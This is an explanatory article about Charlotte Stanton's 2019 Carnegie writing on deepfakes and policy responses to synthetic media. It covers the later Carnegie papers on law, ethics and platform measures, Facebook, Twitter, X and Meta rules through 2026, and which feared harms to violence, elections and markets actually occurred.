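# Charlotte Stanton on Deepfakes and How Governments Should Respond to Synthetic Media

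## What Stanton wrote in 2019

A deepfake is a realistic video, image or audio recording, made with artificial intelligence (AI), in which a person appears to do or say something they did not. The word combines "deep learning", the kind of AI used, with "fake". The word spread from Reddit, where a user had begun posting pornographic videos edited to show celebrities' faces. In 2018, publicly available software let people with no special training make deepfakes, and lawyers and legislators started to worry that these could harm elections, diplomacy and public trust.

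Charlotte Stanton came to the subject of deepfakes from international affairs. She was the first director of the Silicon Valley office of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, and has since left Carnegie. Her Carnegie staff biography, *Charlotte Stanton*, lists her field as the international implications of advanced technologies, particularly AI. In 2018 and 2019 she met privately with platform staff and other experts to discuss fake media in elections, according to the acknowledgments of a later Carnegie paper. She has written only a few pages on deepfakes herself, mainly *How Should Countries Tackle Deepfakes?* (2019), nine questions and answers that Carnegie published on 28 January that year.

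### How deepfakes worked at the time

Stanton explains the technique in terms of an impersonator and a target. An algorithm learns from videos of both, then generates a new video in which the target moves and talks the way the impersonator did. More footage makes the imitation better, so politicians with hours of speeches online were easy targets.

Stanton does not explain how deepfakes are made, though her remarks on detection depend on it. *In Ictu Oculi* (Li, Chang and Lyu, 2018) describes making test fakes with DeepFake, a software tool that had appeared early that year. A program finds the face in every frame, marks the eyes, nose and mouth, and turns and scales the face to a standard position. A neural network trained on tens of thousands of images converts it into another person's face. The program then warps the new face back into the frame, keeps only the area from the eyebrows to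 the bottom of the mouth, and blurs the edge to hide the join.

According to Stanton, the easiest platforms required only an internet connection and pictures of someone's face, and amateurs could already make fakes that many people would think were real. *Deep Fakes*, a long study that the American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron posted in July 2018, describes a trial that partly supports these claims. A New York Times reporter gave FakeApp, a desktop program, 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of the actor Chris Pratt, and got a semi-realistic video. To make a realistic one, with himself as the television host Jimmy Kimmel, he needed help from someone experienced in blending faces and footage.

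Later tools could fake a speech without an impersonator. The person who made the fake speech covered in Full Fact's *Video of Donald Trump talking about India and Pakistan is a deepfake* typed the words into a program that read them aloud in a clone of Trump's voice, and altered only the lower part of his face.

Stanton writes that deepfakes carry no obvious or consistent signature, so forensic experts must sometimes look for oddities in breathing, pulse or blinking. She adds that people blink more when they talk, and that the subjects of deepfakes did not. She names no source for this, but Li and colleagues had published the same cues in June 2018. They explained that few training pictures show people with their eyes shut, so the network rarely learned to draw closed eyes. They put the average at 17 blinks a minute at rest and 26 in conversation. They also noted that people blink less while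 reading and that politicians on camera are often reading, which makes the cue less reliable for the people Stanton had in mind. Their detector scored 0.99, where 1 is perfect, at telling open eyes from closed ones, but this is little evidence of how well it would tell real videos from fake ones. A forger could also fix the weakness by adding pictures of closed eyes to the training set.

### The harms she named

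Stanton asks only about damage to "global markets or international affairs". She writes that deepfakes could incite political violence, sabotage elections and unsettle diplomatic relations.

Her example is a video that the Belgian social democratic party sp.a posted on 20 May 2018, in which Donald Trump seemed to boast of leaving the Paris climate agreement and to tell Belgians to do the same. Schenk (2018) showed in *Belgian Social Democrat Party Uses Faked Trump Video In Climate Change Campaign* that it was an advertisement for a climate petition. Stanton calls the video unsophisticated and fairly easy to dismiss, but reports that it drew hundreds of comments from people outraged that a US president would meddle in Belgium's affairs.

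The party's political director told Poynter (2018) that it had wanted viewers to notice the fake. The fake Trump admits near the end that the video isn't real, but the volume dips at that point and several of the top commenters missed it. The video had more than 100,000 views by early June. This is decent evidence that a crude fake can mislead people who aren't listening closely, even when it includes such an admission. It is thin evidence of a danger to diplomacy, since Stanton reports no effect beyond angry comments.

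Her other example is a study by German researchers, with a split-screen video in which Vladimir Putin, George W. Bush and Trump copy a researcher's expressions as he speaks. She does not name the study, but her description fits *Face2Face* (Thies, Zollhöfer and colleagues, 2020), which first appeared in 2016. The software represents a face as an average face adjusted by 80 numbers for shape, 80 for how the skin reflects light and 76 for expression. It estimates these numbers for the person at the webcam and the politician in the video, transfers only the change in expression, and redraws the politician's face in real time. It fills in the inside of the mouth with the best match from the politician's own footage.

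That is computer graphics, with no deep learning. The Belgian video probably used none either. Conner Rousseau, who ran sp.a's social media, told Poynter that he had made it in a few hours in Adobe After Effects, a standard visual effects program. A misleading recording made with ordinary editing rather than AI is now called a cheapfake. So neither of Stanton's political examples clearly meets her own definition, which requires AI. Her worry still applies, because such videos can deceive viewers whether or not they were made with AI. But a law or detector that covered only AI would have missed both videos.

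Stanton also writes that a deepfake could humiliate or blackmail someone, or supply false evidence that an organisation's leaders had behaved badly, perhaps enough to make its share price plunge. She argues that people tend to believe what they see and that social media spreads unverified material quickly. Chesney and Citron list nearly the same harms at greater length and add that a fake does the most damage just before an irreversible decision, such as a vote, because the correction arrives too late.

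Stanton's piece on how countries should tackle deepfakes leaves out sexual deepfakes, the one abuse that was already common. A Reddit forum for fake sex videos of female celebrities had gathered more than 100,000 users before it closed. Chesney and Citron discuss such videos prominently and expected most victims to be women. The videos are a form of what is now called non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of a person, real or faked, that are made or shared without their consent. Stanton's focus on markets and international affairs only partly explains the omission.

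The last harm she names involves real recordings. Someone caught behaving badly on video could call the video a deepfake, and a public that had heard a great deal about deepfakes might believe the claim. Chesney and Citron named the benefit of such a denial the liar's dividend. They treat it as different in kind from the other harms and argue that it grows in proportion to the success of efforts to educate the public, which is a problem for anyone who writes a public warning about deepfakes. Stanton repeats their point that awareness makes people more sceptical, but she does not ask what it means for policies intended to raise awareness.

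She also cites one benefit. The ALS Association had teamed up with Lyrebird, a voice-cloning company, to record people with ALS, a disease that can take away speech, so that software could recreate their voices later. When Global News tried Lyrebird in February 2018, the syllables came out in the right order, but the voice did not sound quite right.

### Her survey of governments

Stanton's survey of what governments were doing describes the situation in 2018. She dates both the Belgian video and the European Union's disinformation strategy to "earlier this year", although they appeared in May and April 2018 and her piece came out the following January. She also treats an event of November 2018 as recent. She therefore probably wrote much of the text in the last weeks of 2018. She seems to have revised it before publication, because she calls Carlos Curbelo a former representative, and he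 left Congress only in January 2019.

Stanton puts the EU ahead of everyone else. She likes two parts of its strategy: guidelines meant to help people tell where information came from, how it was produced and whether to trust it, and an independent European network of fact-checkers. Both appear in the European Commission's *Tackling online disinformation* (2018). The Commission mentioned deepfakes there only in passing, as a cheap new means of manipulating opinion, and observed that most known disinformation still consisted of written articles. It also wanted platforms to adopt a code of practice, and said regulation might follow if the results were disappointing. Stanton leaves that out, although platforms are central to her own proposals.

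Stanton found concern about deepfakes in both parties and both chambers of the US Congress. Her main evidence is a letter of 13 September 2018 from Curbelo, Adam Schiff and Stephanie Murphy to Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence. *U.S. Lawmakers Sound Alarm Over the Threat of ‘Deep Fakes’* (Vanian, 2018) reports that the three asked the intelligence agencies to assess how foreign governments could use deepfakes and to identify technical countermeasures. They also wanted a record of any cases so far, according to CyberScoop, and an answer by 14 December, after the midterm elections.

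Stanton says only that she had seen no statement or action from the Chinese government expressing concern. She notes instead that the state news agency, Xinhua, was experimenting with digital newsreaders. *And now for something completely different* (Cadell, 2018) reports that Xinhua and the technology firm Sogou showed one, modelled on a real presenter, at a conference in Wuzhen that November.

### Her three proposals

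Stanton wants countries to define which uses of deepfakes are inappropriate. The same technique can help a patient with ALS or a blackmailer, so society has to decide which uses it will accept. An agreed definition would also help social media companies police their platforms. She does not say who should write the definition or whether it should be a law.

Chesney and Citron reject a general ban on deepfakes in the United States. They argue that it would cover art, parody and harmless editing, and that officials would be tempted to use it to prosecute their critics. It would also probably fail in court, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that speech does not lose constitutional protection merely because it is false. They see room for narrower rules against fakes that amount to fraud, defamation of private persons, blackmail or incitement to imminent violence.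 Stanton's proposal is consistent with this position but much more limited.

Her most specific idea is a "deepfakes information sharing act", modelled on the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from lawsuits when they share data about cyber threats. Under her version, a platform that found a malicious deepfake could warn other platforms before it reached them, and news agencies before it entered the mainstream news. She does not say which legal obstacles prevented such warnings in 2019. The analogy with cybersecurity is also imperfect, because engineers can usually agree on what counts as malware, while calling a video malicious requires a judgement about its context and intent. Reviewers would have disagreed about the sp.a video, for example, so effective information sharing would depend on a good definition of a malicious deepfake.

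Stanton writes that governments need, "at a minimum", to fund media forensics, the techniques for working out from a recording itself whether someone has faked or altered it. She describes an arms race between the algorithms that make deepfakes and those that detect them. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was already paying for detection work, and she wanted such spending to continue, if not increase, so that detection could keep pace.

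Chesney and Citron were much less hopeful about detection. They report that DARPA's own project manager doubted its prospects, and they quote the forensics expert Hany Farid, who thought conclusive tests were decades away. Even good detection software on the large platforms would not help the victim of a fake shared among a few colleagues. If they were right, the measure Stanton regarded as the bare minimum was not certain to work.

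Stanton's proposals would help companies that already wanted to act, but none of them puts a duty on platforms. Chesney and Citron wanted to create one by amending Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. Under their proposal, a company would keep its protection only if it took reasonable steps against illegal uses of its service.

Stanton concludes that nobody had yet used a deepfake to incite violence or disrupt an election, but that the technology to do so existed. She warns that this left countries "a shrinking window of opportunity" to protect themselves before a catastrophe.

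Jeffrey Westling of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, took the opposite view that same week in Techdirt's *Deep Fakes* (2019). He argued that people had predicted the death of truth when Photoshop appeared in 1990, and that it never came. The public learned that photographs could lie and began to judge them by their source, while newspapers protected their reputations. In 2003, for example, the Los Angeles Times dismissed a man who had altered pictures from the Iraq War. Westling said no major legislation had been necessary. He granted that deepfakes are easier to make and travel faster, but he expected awareness to prevent most of the harm.

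The Photoshop comparison is a fair reason to doubt predictions of a single deepfake catastrophe. It is a weaker answer to the liar's dividend, because the public awareness Westling relies on also makes it easier for liars to dismiss real footage as fake. His best answer is that people can fall back on trusted sources, but that works only where enough people trust the same ones.

### A change of emphasis in May 2019

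Stanton returned to the subject on 15 May 2019 in *Joining the Partnership on AI*, a short note on Carnegie's entry into the Partnership on AI, which brings together technology companies, researchers and civil society groups. This time she wrote of synthetic media, meaning images, audio or video created with AI. She again gave the ALS example and warned that a false recording of a political leader could set off unrest.

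In January, Stanton had put the discrediting of real recordings last in her list of harms, introducing it with the words "could even". In May she called it "perhaps more worrisome" than the fakes themselves, because a flood of synthetic media could make the public sceptical of authentic media. She had addressed all her January advice to governments, but in May she wrote that keeping the public's trust requires cooperation between journalists, civil society organisations and social media platforms. She did not include governments in that list, although she mentioned them one paragraph earlier when discussing the safety of AI systems. These changes may partly reflect the occasion, since she was explaining why Carnegie had joined a partnership. But the new remedy also suits the problem, because although forensic tools can help to show that a video is genuine, the public still needs to hear this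 from someone they believe.

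## The Carnegie meetings, their papers and the platform rules of 2020

When Stanton called in May 2019 for journalists, civil society groups and platforms to cooperate, she had already been bringing some of them together in private. Carnegie wanted to keep faked and doctored recordings from disrupting the November 2020 US presidential election. The main public record of the project is an introduction with four short papers by outside scholars, *The Legal, Ethical, and Efficacy Dimensions of Managing Synthetic and Manipulated Media* (Stanton, Kadri and colleagues, 2019). In it, Carnegie says it convened more than 100 experts from three dozen organisations, inside and outside Silicon Valley. In a later Carnegie Endowment paper, the author thanks Stanton and "more than three dozen" platform representatives, technologists and other experts who met in 2018 and 2019. This smaller figure may cover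 only some of the meetings.

Carnegie says the participants reached a common understanding of the threat and wrote definitions of "inappropriate" election-related media, and that these definitions "have informed platform content moderation policies". It also says the meetings gave platforms playbooks of effective and ethical responses. Carnegie does not seem to have published the definitions or the playbooks, so the best evidence of what the meetings covered is the four papers it commissioned to brief the participants, though these don't show what anyone agreed on.

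Besides synthetic media, the papers cover "manipulated media", meaning all other digitally falsified images, video and audio, including cheapfakes. In May 2019, a cheapfake caught Facebook unprepared.

### The Pelosi video and a plan for campaigns

The video made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, appear to slur her speech. According to the Los Angeles Times, Facebook left it up despite calls from Pelosi and other politicians to take it down. The company took more than a day to label the video as fake and cut its distribution. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later called the delay an "execution mistake".

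Katherine Charlet, who directed Carnegie's technology programme, and Danielle Citron thought campaigns should prepare for worse. In *Campaigns Must Prepare for Deepfakes* (2019), they advised every presidential campaign to promise not to spread fakes of its opponents, to learn each platform's rules and to name a team that could manage an incident. Staff should rehearse likely attacks and get to know people at the platforms, fact-checking organisations and large news outlets. They should also draft web pages in advance and arrange quick access to original footage of the candidate, so that they could reply to a fake with the genuine clip. When a fake appeared, the campaign would first judge how harmful it was and how fast it was spreading. A video that falsely showed a candidate preferring Coke to Pepsi, for example, would not matter much.

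Most of this is sensible for a campaign with lawyers and a press office. The advice about original footage would have worked well against the Pelosi video, which altered a real recording. It is less useful against a fully synthesised speech, which has no original to show.

### What American law could reach

Thomas Kadri, then a fellow at Yale Law School, wrote the legal paper. Kadri argues, much as Chesney and Citron had, that an outright ban on synthetic and manipulated media would breach the First Amendment's protection of free speech. He also thinks many fakes are valuable. One of his examples of valuable political speech is the Belgian video of Trump, which the party said it had made to start a debate about climate change. Stanton had used the same video as a warning. Both views are reasonable, which makes it hard to write a definition of inappropriate media that a platform could apply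 quickly.

Kadri then reviews the claims a victim could bring. He considers defamation more promising than most, along with "false light", a related claim against creating a harmful false impression of someone. A candidate suing for defamation would have to show that the maker knew the fake was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, while a private person would have to prove only negligence. The candidate would probably also have to show that people reasonably believed the fake, since courts tend to treat unbelievable fakes as satire. Someone who makes a deepfake almost certainly knows it is false, so candidates should have little trouble proving knowledge against the maker, but it would be much harder to prove against the thousands of people who share the video believing it.

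The other civil claims are weaker. A person can sue over the unauthorised use of their likeness, but the law makes exceptions for newsworthy material, and some states restrict the claim to commercial uses such as advertising. A claim for emotional distress requires extreme and outrageous conduct. Copyright law offers a takedown procedure, but the copyright usually belongs to whoever made the original recording, so a politician filmed by a broadcaster would usually have no claim. The forger could also argue fair use.

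Criminal law covers some fakes, such as those that amount to cyberstalking or impersonating a federal official for gain. Some states have also made it a crime to lie in order to influence an election, but courts had struck down most of those laws by the time Kadri wrote. He also thought federal agencies could do little. The Federal Election Commission, for instance, does not regulate the truth of campaign speech.

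Even a good legal claim may be useless in practice. Victims often cannot find the person who made a fake, or that person lives abroad. A lawsuit is expensive and draws more attention to the recording, and a court would be unlikely to decide the case before the election was over.

Section 230 protects the platforms from nearly all of these claims, unless hosting a fake violates federal criminal law or intellectual property law. A platform can also remove any content without becoming liable for what it leaves up. Since the First Amendment limits what Congress could require of platforms, Kadri concludes that they will be largely free to set their own rules.

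### Which fakes are unethical, and who should act

David Danks, a philosopher and psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Jack Parker, a doctoral student there, wrote the two papers on ethics. They begin with the interests of everyone a fake affects. Its maker has an interest in free expression, its viewers in not being deceived, and its target in safety, reputation and control over their image. The platform wants to be seen as impartial, and the public needs evidence it can trust. A fake meant to influence the 2020 election would harm most of these interests, so Danks and Parker conclude that people should treat such fakes as ethically problematic by default. Anyone defending one would have to show that it serves something more important.

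They apply this default even to satire, arguing that the public's interest in accurate information about a candidate's views is probably much stronger than the satirist's interest. This seems too strict, because satire that nobody takes literally doesn't deprive anyone of accurate information.

Danks and Parker think a clear and lasting label makes a fake easier to defend but not always acceptable, because people struggle to remember later which things were fiction. They also expect confidence in real recordings to fall once people believe fakes are common, and they do not think even perfect labelling would prevent this.

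In their second paper, on what platforms should do, Danks and Parker place the main duty to reduce harm on the companies, because they have more information and power than users. They support teaching people to recognise fakes, but note that this shifts work onto users who have done nothing wrong.

They propose that a platform may remove a fake if it presents false information about someone without their consent and will probably do that person significant harm, including harm to reputation. A platform that can quickly restore a video removed by mistake may act on a lower likelihood of harm, because the damage a fake does cannot be undone. They consider labels almost always permissible, as long as the people who apply them have no political or financial stake in the decision.

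### What worked in tests

Megan Metzger, a researcher at Stanford University, reviewed the evidence on what platforms could do about deepfakes. She separated measures that reduce how many people see a fake from measures that reduce how many believe it. Few researchers had tested either kind on deepfakes, so she relied heavily on studies of written misinformation.

Removal stops people from seeing a fake on one platform, but they may still find it on another or on the news, as happened with the Pelosi video. Downranking leaves a post up but lowers its place in the feed, so fewer people see it. Facebook said this cut the spread of a post by about 80 per cent, but Metzger cites no independent check of that figure. Downranking is impossible on messaging services such as WhatsApp, which have no ranked feed.

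WhatsApp had instead limited how widely users could forward a message. Melo and colleagues found that such limits could slow a message's spread in public WhatsApp groups about tenfold, though the most viral messages still eventually reached the whole network. Metzger also reports a 25 per cent fall in shares overall. If a fake were released the night before a vote, a delay might be enough to keep it from influencing the result.

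Metzger found only two studies of how warnings affect belief in deepfakes. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed people a deepfake of Barack Obama saying things that seemed out of character. When the video also revealed that it was fake, fewer viewers were unsure and more were confident that its contents were false, but the share who seemed to believe it stayed at about 16 per cent.

Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online threats, ran two experiments comparing different warnings. About 70 per cent of participants recognised a synthetic video as fabricated when they had to click through a warning page before watching it, compared with about 50 per cent when the notice appeared inside the video. Participants also identified videos as "fabricated" much more readily than as "fake". Jigsaw gave Metzger these results privately. She gives no figure for people who saw no warning, so it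 isn't clear how much either warning helped.

The older research on written misinformation supports the same conclusion. Warnings work better before people see a false claim than afterwards, and specific corrections work better than general ones. Labeling a claim "rated false" reduced belief in it more than labeling it "disputed" did. Metzger suspects that text labels may be weaker on video, because people remember pictures better than words.

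These studies tested labels that were already on the right videos. Metzger's paper does not address how hard it is to find fakes, although every measure she discusses depends on finding them.

### The disagreement over downranking

Metzger regards downranking as an effective way to reduce exposure without full removal. Danks and Parker advise against it by default. They argue that if a fake is harmful enough to justify interference, the platform should usually remove it or limit how people share it. That leaves only a narrow range of cases for downranking, and a platform trying to identify them would probably catch too many posts or too few. They acknowledge that many platforms downrank content anyway.

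The argument against downranking is not very convincing, although a measure can work well and still be wrong. Downranking interferes with speech less than removal does, so less harm should be needed to justify it, and many fakes may do a moderate amount of harm. Facebook evidently put the Pelosi video in that category. Danks and Parker also approve of limits on sharing whenever a fake is likely to do harm, and they admit that the line between such limits and downranking is fuzzy. Secrecy would be a stronger objection, because users can see that a platform has labelled their post but may never learn that fewer people are seeing it.

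### The rules of January and February 2020

On 6 January 2020, Facebook announced that it would remove edited videos that met two conditions (post excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Facebook announces ban on manipulated media*, 2020). The editing had to be invisible to an average person and likely to convince them that someone in the video had said words they did not say. The editing also had to be done by AI. The rule exempted parody and satire. Two days later, Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of content policy, explained the rule to Congress (*Testimony of Monika Bickert*, 2020). She said that videos edited only by splicing, to cut words or change their order, also fell outside the ban. Fact-checkers could still rate them false, in which case Facebook would downrank them and cover them with a warning screen.

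This narrow rule covered only words, so a deepfake of a candidate silently taking a bribe would not have met its conditions. The Pelosi video would not have met them either. Her spokesman, Drew Hammill, said the real problem was Facebook's refusal to stop disinformation. Hyperallergic's *Critics Say Facebook's Measures to Limit Manipulated Videos Are Insufficient* also quotes the company's defence that the videos would remain available elsewhere if it removed them, whereas a label gave people context. Metzger makes the same point about removal, but it applies just as much to the deepfakes that Facebook had decided to remove.

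Twitter announced its rule in February and began applying labels on 5 March. The rule applied whether or not a recording had been made with AI. Staff would consider whether someone had significantly altered or fabricated the recording, whether the user had shared it deceptively, and whether it was likely to cause serious harm. They might label a post for alteration or deception, and would probably remove it if serious harm was also likely. Yoel Roth, Twitter's head of site integrity, said the company would have labelled the Pelosi video and left it up. Twitter's list of harms included violence, stalking and voter suppression, but not damage to reputation, which Danks and Parker had counted as a ground for removal.

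Carnegie's claim to have informed platform policy is plausible but hard to confirm. Platform staff attended its meetings. Twitter's rule covered "synthetic and manipulated media", a phrase Carnegie also used, and depended on context and harm, much as Danks and Parker recommended. But neither Twitter nor Facebook mentioned Carnegie when describing whom it had consulted. Bickert told Congress that Facebook had spoken to more than 50 experts around the world. On Twitter's blog, Roth and Achuthan cited unnamed academics and civil society groups, and more than 6,500 responses from the public. Twitter could have arrived at its rule from those responses alone. Nearly nine in ten respondents accepted warning labels, and over 90 per cent supported removal where someone clearly intended certain kinds of harm, but only 55 per cent of US respondents accepted removing all misleading altered media.

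The two companies also disagreed about whether a rule should depend on the use of AI, which they probably wouldn't have done if both had adopted the same definitions. The dates don't establish whether the definitions shaped the rules. Carnegie's page is dated 15 November 2019, before either announcement, but Metzger's paper cites a message of 15 January 2020, so Carnegie must have revised the page later. Its statement that the definitions "have informed" platform policies may refer to drafts or to finished rules. At most, the meetings seem to have contributed to decisions on which the companies were also consulting many other people.

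### What has replaced the rules

Much of Twitter's rule survives on X, as Elon Musk renamed the platform. By April 2023, Twitter's *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* (2023) also covered genuine recordings that users presented in a false context. The company later merged this policy into X's *Authenticity* (2025), a wider set of rules on spam, scams and impersonation. The merged policy still prohibits deceptive media that could cause serious harm or widespread confusion on public issues, but says that X might not act when it cannot reliably tell whether something is misleading. X's *California Terms of Service Report* says the merger changed no policy language. However, the 2023 version said that Twitter might label misleading posts, and the 2025 list of penalties does not include such labels. Labels returned in January 2026, when Musk promoted a new "Manipulated media" warning, according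 to PetaPixel's *Elon Musk Announces ‘Manipulated Media’ Label on X Images* (2026).

In March 2026, after fake footage of the fighting in Iran had spread widely, X added a financial penalty. The Source's *X Introduces Penalties for Creators Posting Misleading AI War ‘Content’* (2026) reports that creators who post AI-generated war footage without a label lose their share of advertising and other revenue for 90 days, and permanently after a second violation. The Times of Israel's *X to crack down on AI-generated war footage* points out that the rule does not affect most users, because X does not pay them, and does not cover photographs. Metzger reviewed the evidence and found no public research on whether cutting off a creator's income works.

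Meta, as Facebook's parent company is now called, changed its policy more sharply. An analysis from Loyola University Chicago compared versions of its policy page and found that in July 2024 the company moved manipulated media from the material it removes to the material it labels. Labelling also caused problems when Instagram put "Made With AI" on photographs with only minor edits, and Meta changed the wording to "AI Info".

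Since then the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what stays online, has found that the company often fails to label fakes at all. One case concerned an AI-generated video of destruction in Haifa, which a Facebook page posted during the Israel-Iran war of June 2025. The video drew more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but neither Meta nor its fact-checkers reviewed it. In *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*, published in March 2026, the board said that Meta should have applied its "High Risk AI" label and that the company relied too much on users to disclose AI use. Some members also wanted Meta to downrank videos with that label or stop recommending them.

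The second case shows how much the policy had changed since 2020. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a realistic video in which a Labour councillor in Scotland appeared to excuse rape by refugees. The councillor and another person reported it, but no human at Meta reviewed the post until the Oversight Board took up the case. Meta then decided that the video broke no rule and did not need an AI label. Under the rule of January 2020 it would probably have qualified for removal, since it seems to have used AI to make her say things she had not said. The board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* records that in September 2026 a majority ordered Meta to remove it as hate speech against refugees. A majority would not have removed it as misinformation alone, but thought it should have carried the "High Risk AI" label. The board added that local politicians often lack the resources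 to respond to such fakes, so many of them would be unable to make the preparations that Charlet and Citron recommended.

On 2 December 2026 Meta announced that users of Facebook and Instagram must label realistic AI-generated images, video and audio. It will limit the reach of posts that break the rule and stop recommending repeat offenders to new people. Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, reports that creators can become eligible for recommendation again by admitting that they used AI. The penalty depends on disclosure rather than harm, so Meta can limit the reach of a harmless unlabelled scene but not of a labelled fake of a politician, unless the fake breaks another rule. Dupré also doubts that Meta will enforce the policy well, because its platforms have repeatedly failed to remove realistic AI videos of child abuse.

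## Which of the harms came about, 2019 to 2026

Stanton wrote in late January 2019 that nobody had yet used a deepfake to incite violence. Three weeks earlier, soldiers in Gabon had attempted a coup, partly because of a video that many people there took for a deepfake.

### Violence and diplomacy

Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, had been abroad for medical treatment since October 2018, and some people said he was dead. In December the vice-president announced that Bongo had suffered a stroke. The government then released a video of his usual New Year's address, in which his face looked stiff and his eyes moved out of time with his jaw. Bruno Ben Moubamba, who had twice run against him for president, called it a deepfake. Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019) reports that soldiers launched an unsuccessful coup a week after the release and cited the video's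 oddness as proof that something was wrong with the president.

The video was probably real. Hany Farid thought something didn't look right, and the detection firm Deeptrace did not believe it was a deepfake, but neither would say for certain. Later forensic analysis found no manipulation, according to MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn't the deepfakes themselves*. MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* attributes Bongo's appearance to makeup, poor health and cosmetic surgery.

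Bongo's critics noticed that he blinked only about 13 times in two minutes, less than half the resting average Li and colleagues gave. So the blinking test Stanton recommended for spotting deepfakes would have flagged what seems to have been a genuine recording of a sick man.

The video's role in the coup attempt is uncertain. Internet Without Borders, the digital rights group that drew attention to the case, describes the video in *Gabon* as one of the triggers. Months of official secrecy about the president's health could have provoked the soldiers without it. Gabon is still the clearest case of political violence connected with deepfakes, although it seems to have involved no deepfake.

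In March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers placed a deepfake on a Ukrainian television channel's website in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. The fake was crude, the Ukrainian government had warned people to expect one, and Zelensky quickly posted his own video denying it. There is no sign that any unit surrendered.

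The fake Zelensky video was close to the harm Stanton had feared, but it failed. Zelensky was appearing in new videos almost daily, so Ukrainians had plenty to compare it with. In Gabon, by contrast, nobody had seen Bongo in public for months. In both cases, the quality of the recording seems to have mattered less than what people already knew and whom they trusted.

People who want to incite violence may not need deepfakes. Mother Jones notes that false text and ordinary images had already led to killings in Sri Lanka, Myanmar and India.

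### Elections

Deepfakes have circulated in many elections since 2019. It is much harder to show that one changed a result.

Slovakia is the case people cite most often. Two days before the parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, an audio recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the Progressive Slovakia party, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a journalist. Both said it was fake. The recording was harder to rebut because it appeared during the pre-election period in which Slovak law restricts campaigning. Chesney and Citron had warned about this kind of timing. Šimečka's party finished second, about five percentage points behind Robert Fico's Smer. The result alone isn't enough to show that the recording changed the outcome, though some commentators called this the first election swung by a deepfake. The two parties also differed in many other ways, including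 their positions on Russia and Ukraine.

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the call and said he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. Biden won easily, even though he was a write-in candidate. The call was a real attempt to keep people from voting and may have succeeded with some, but it did not change who won.

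Wider surveys of the 2024 elections also found little effect. VICE's *Did AI deepfakes change the 2024 US election* reports that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found almost no evidence that AI had affected that year's European elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world and judged that half had no deceptive purpose. They argued that the makers of the deceptive ones could have produced similar content cheaply without AI.

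NPR (2024) describes an openly artificial deepfake in which the Indonesian party Golkar showed Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsing its candidates. Suharto's son-in-law, whom Golkar also supported, soon won the presidency. The video can't have convinced many people that Suharto was alive, and NPR offers no evidence that it decided the election.

In the US midterms of November 2026, campaigns used AI on a far larger scale. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) uses the best method for counting their AI ads. The project's researchers follow news reports, look for ads that disclose AI use, and have staff watch for AI visuals in the ads they track. They had found 33 ads by May, with about $20 million spent on them, and 164 by early September, with just under $80 million. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?*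 (2026) put the count by October at 220 ads and more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. After the vote, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that Republican-affiliated groups had placed 90 per cent of the ads.

Wesleyan's figures include any ad made or enhanced with AI, so many of the ads may not be deepfakes. They leave out ads whose use of AI nobody noticed. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reports that more than 70 per cent of the videos did not disclose their use of AI.

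Some of the ads were clearly deepfakes. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". eNCA's *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026) calls the video hyper-real. In Texas, an ad for Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate, used an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico (Walker, *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, 2026).

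Talarico became one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, and he won. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Republicans lost heavily at every level. These results make it hard to argue that deepfakes win elections by themselves, but they don't show that deepfakes had no effect, since Talarico might have won by more without them.

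There is some evidence that a deepfake can persuade an individual viewer. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* describes a Utah Valley University study in which deepfakes swayed opinion as effectively as real recordings, and viewers found them at least as credible. But a single real recording often changes few votes, so an equally persuasive deepfake may not change many either.

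### Markets and fraud

In 2020 Carnegie published *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System*, a study of the harm to markets that Stanton had mentioned. Bateman (2020) worked through ten scenarios, from identity theft to a faked recording of central bankers discussing interest rates. For each one he described how criminals already did something similar without AI, then asked how much AI would help them.

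Bateman distinguished fakes meant for the public from fakes a criminal sends privately to one target, such as a payroll officer. He thought policymakers had neglected the private ones. Platforms and journalists might catch a public video, but hardly anyone monitors phone calls.

Bateman concluded that none of the ten scenarios seriously threatened the global financial system or the markets of healthy, mature economies. He mainly compared them to an incident in April 2013, when hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and announced explosions at the White House. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost $136 billion in three minutes and recovered it in the next three. Nothing similar happened in the United States in the following seven years. Bateman was more worried about emerging markets and countries already in a financial crisis, where people might not believe an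 official denial.

Bateman took the threat to individual companies more seriously. Stanton had suggested that a fake could send a share price plunging. Bateman explained how a forger could profit by betting against a company's shares and then releasing a fake recording of its chief executive making offensive remarks in private. The executive might never prove that the conversation had not taken place. Even if the company exposed the fake quickly, the forger could already have made money. Bateman thought small companies were especially vulnerable because their share prices are easier to move.

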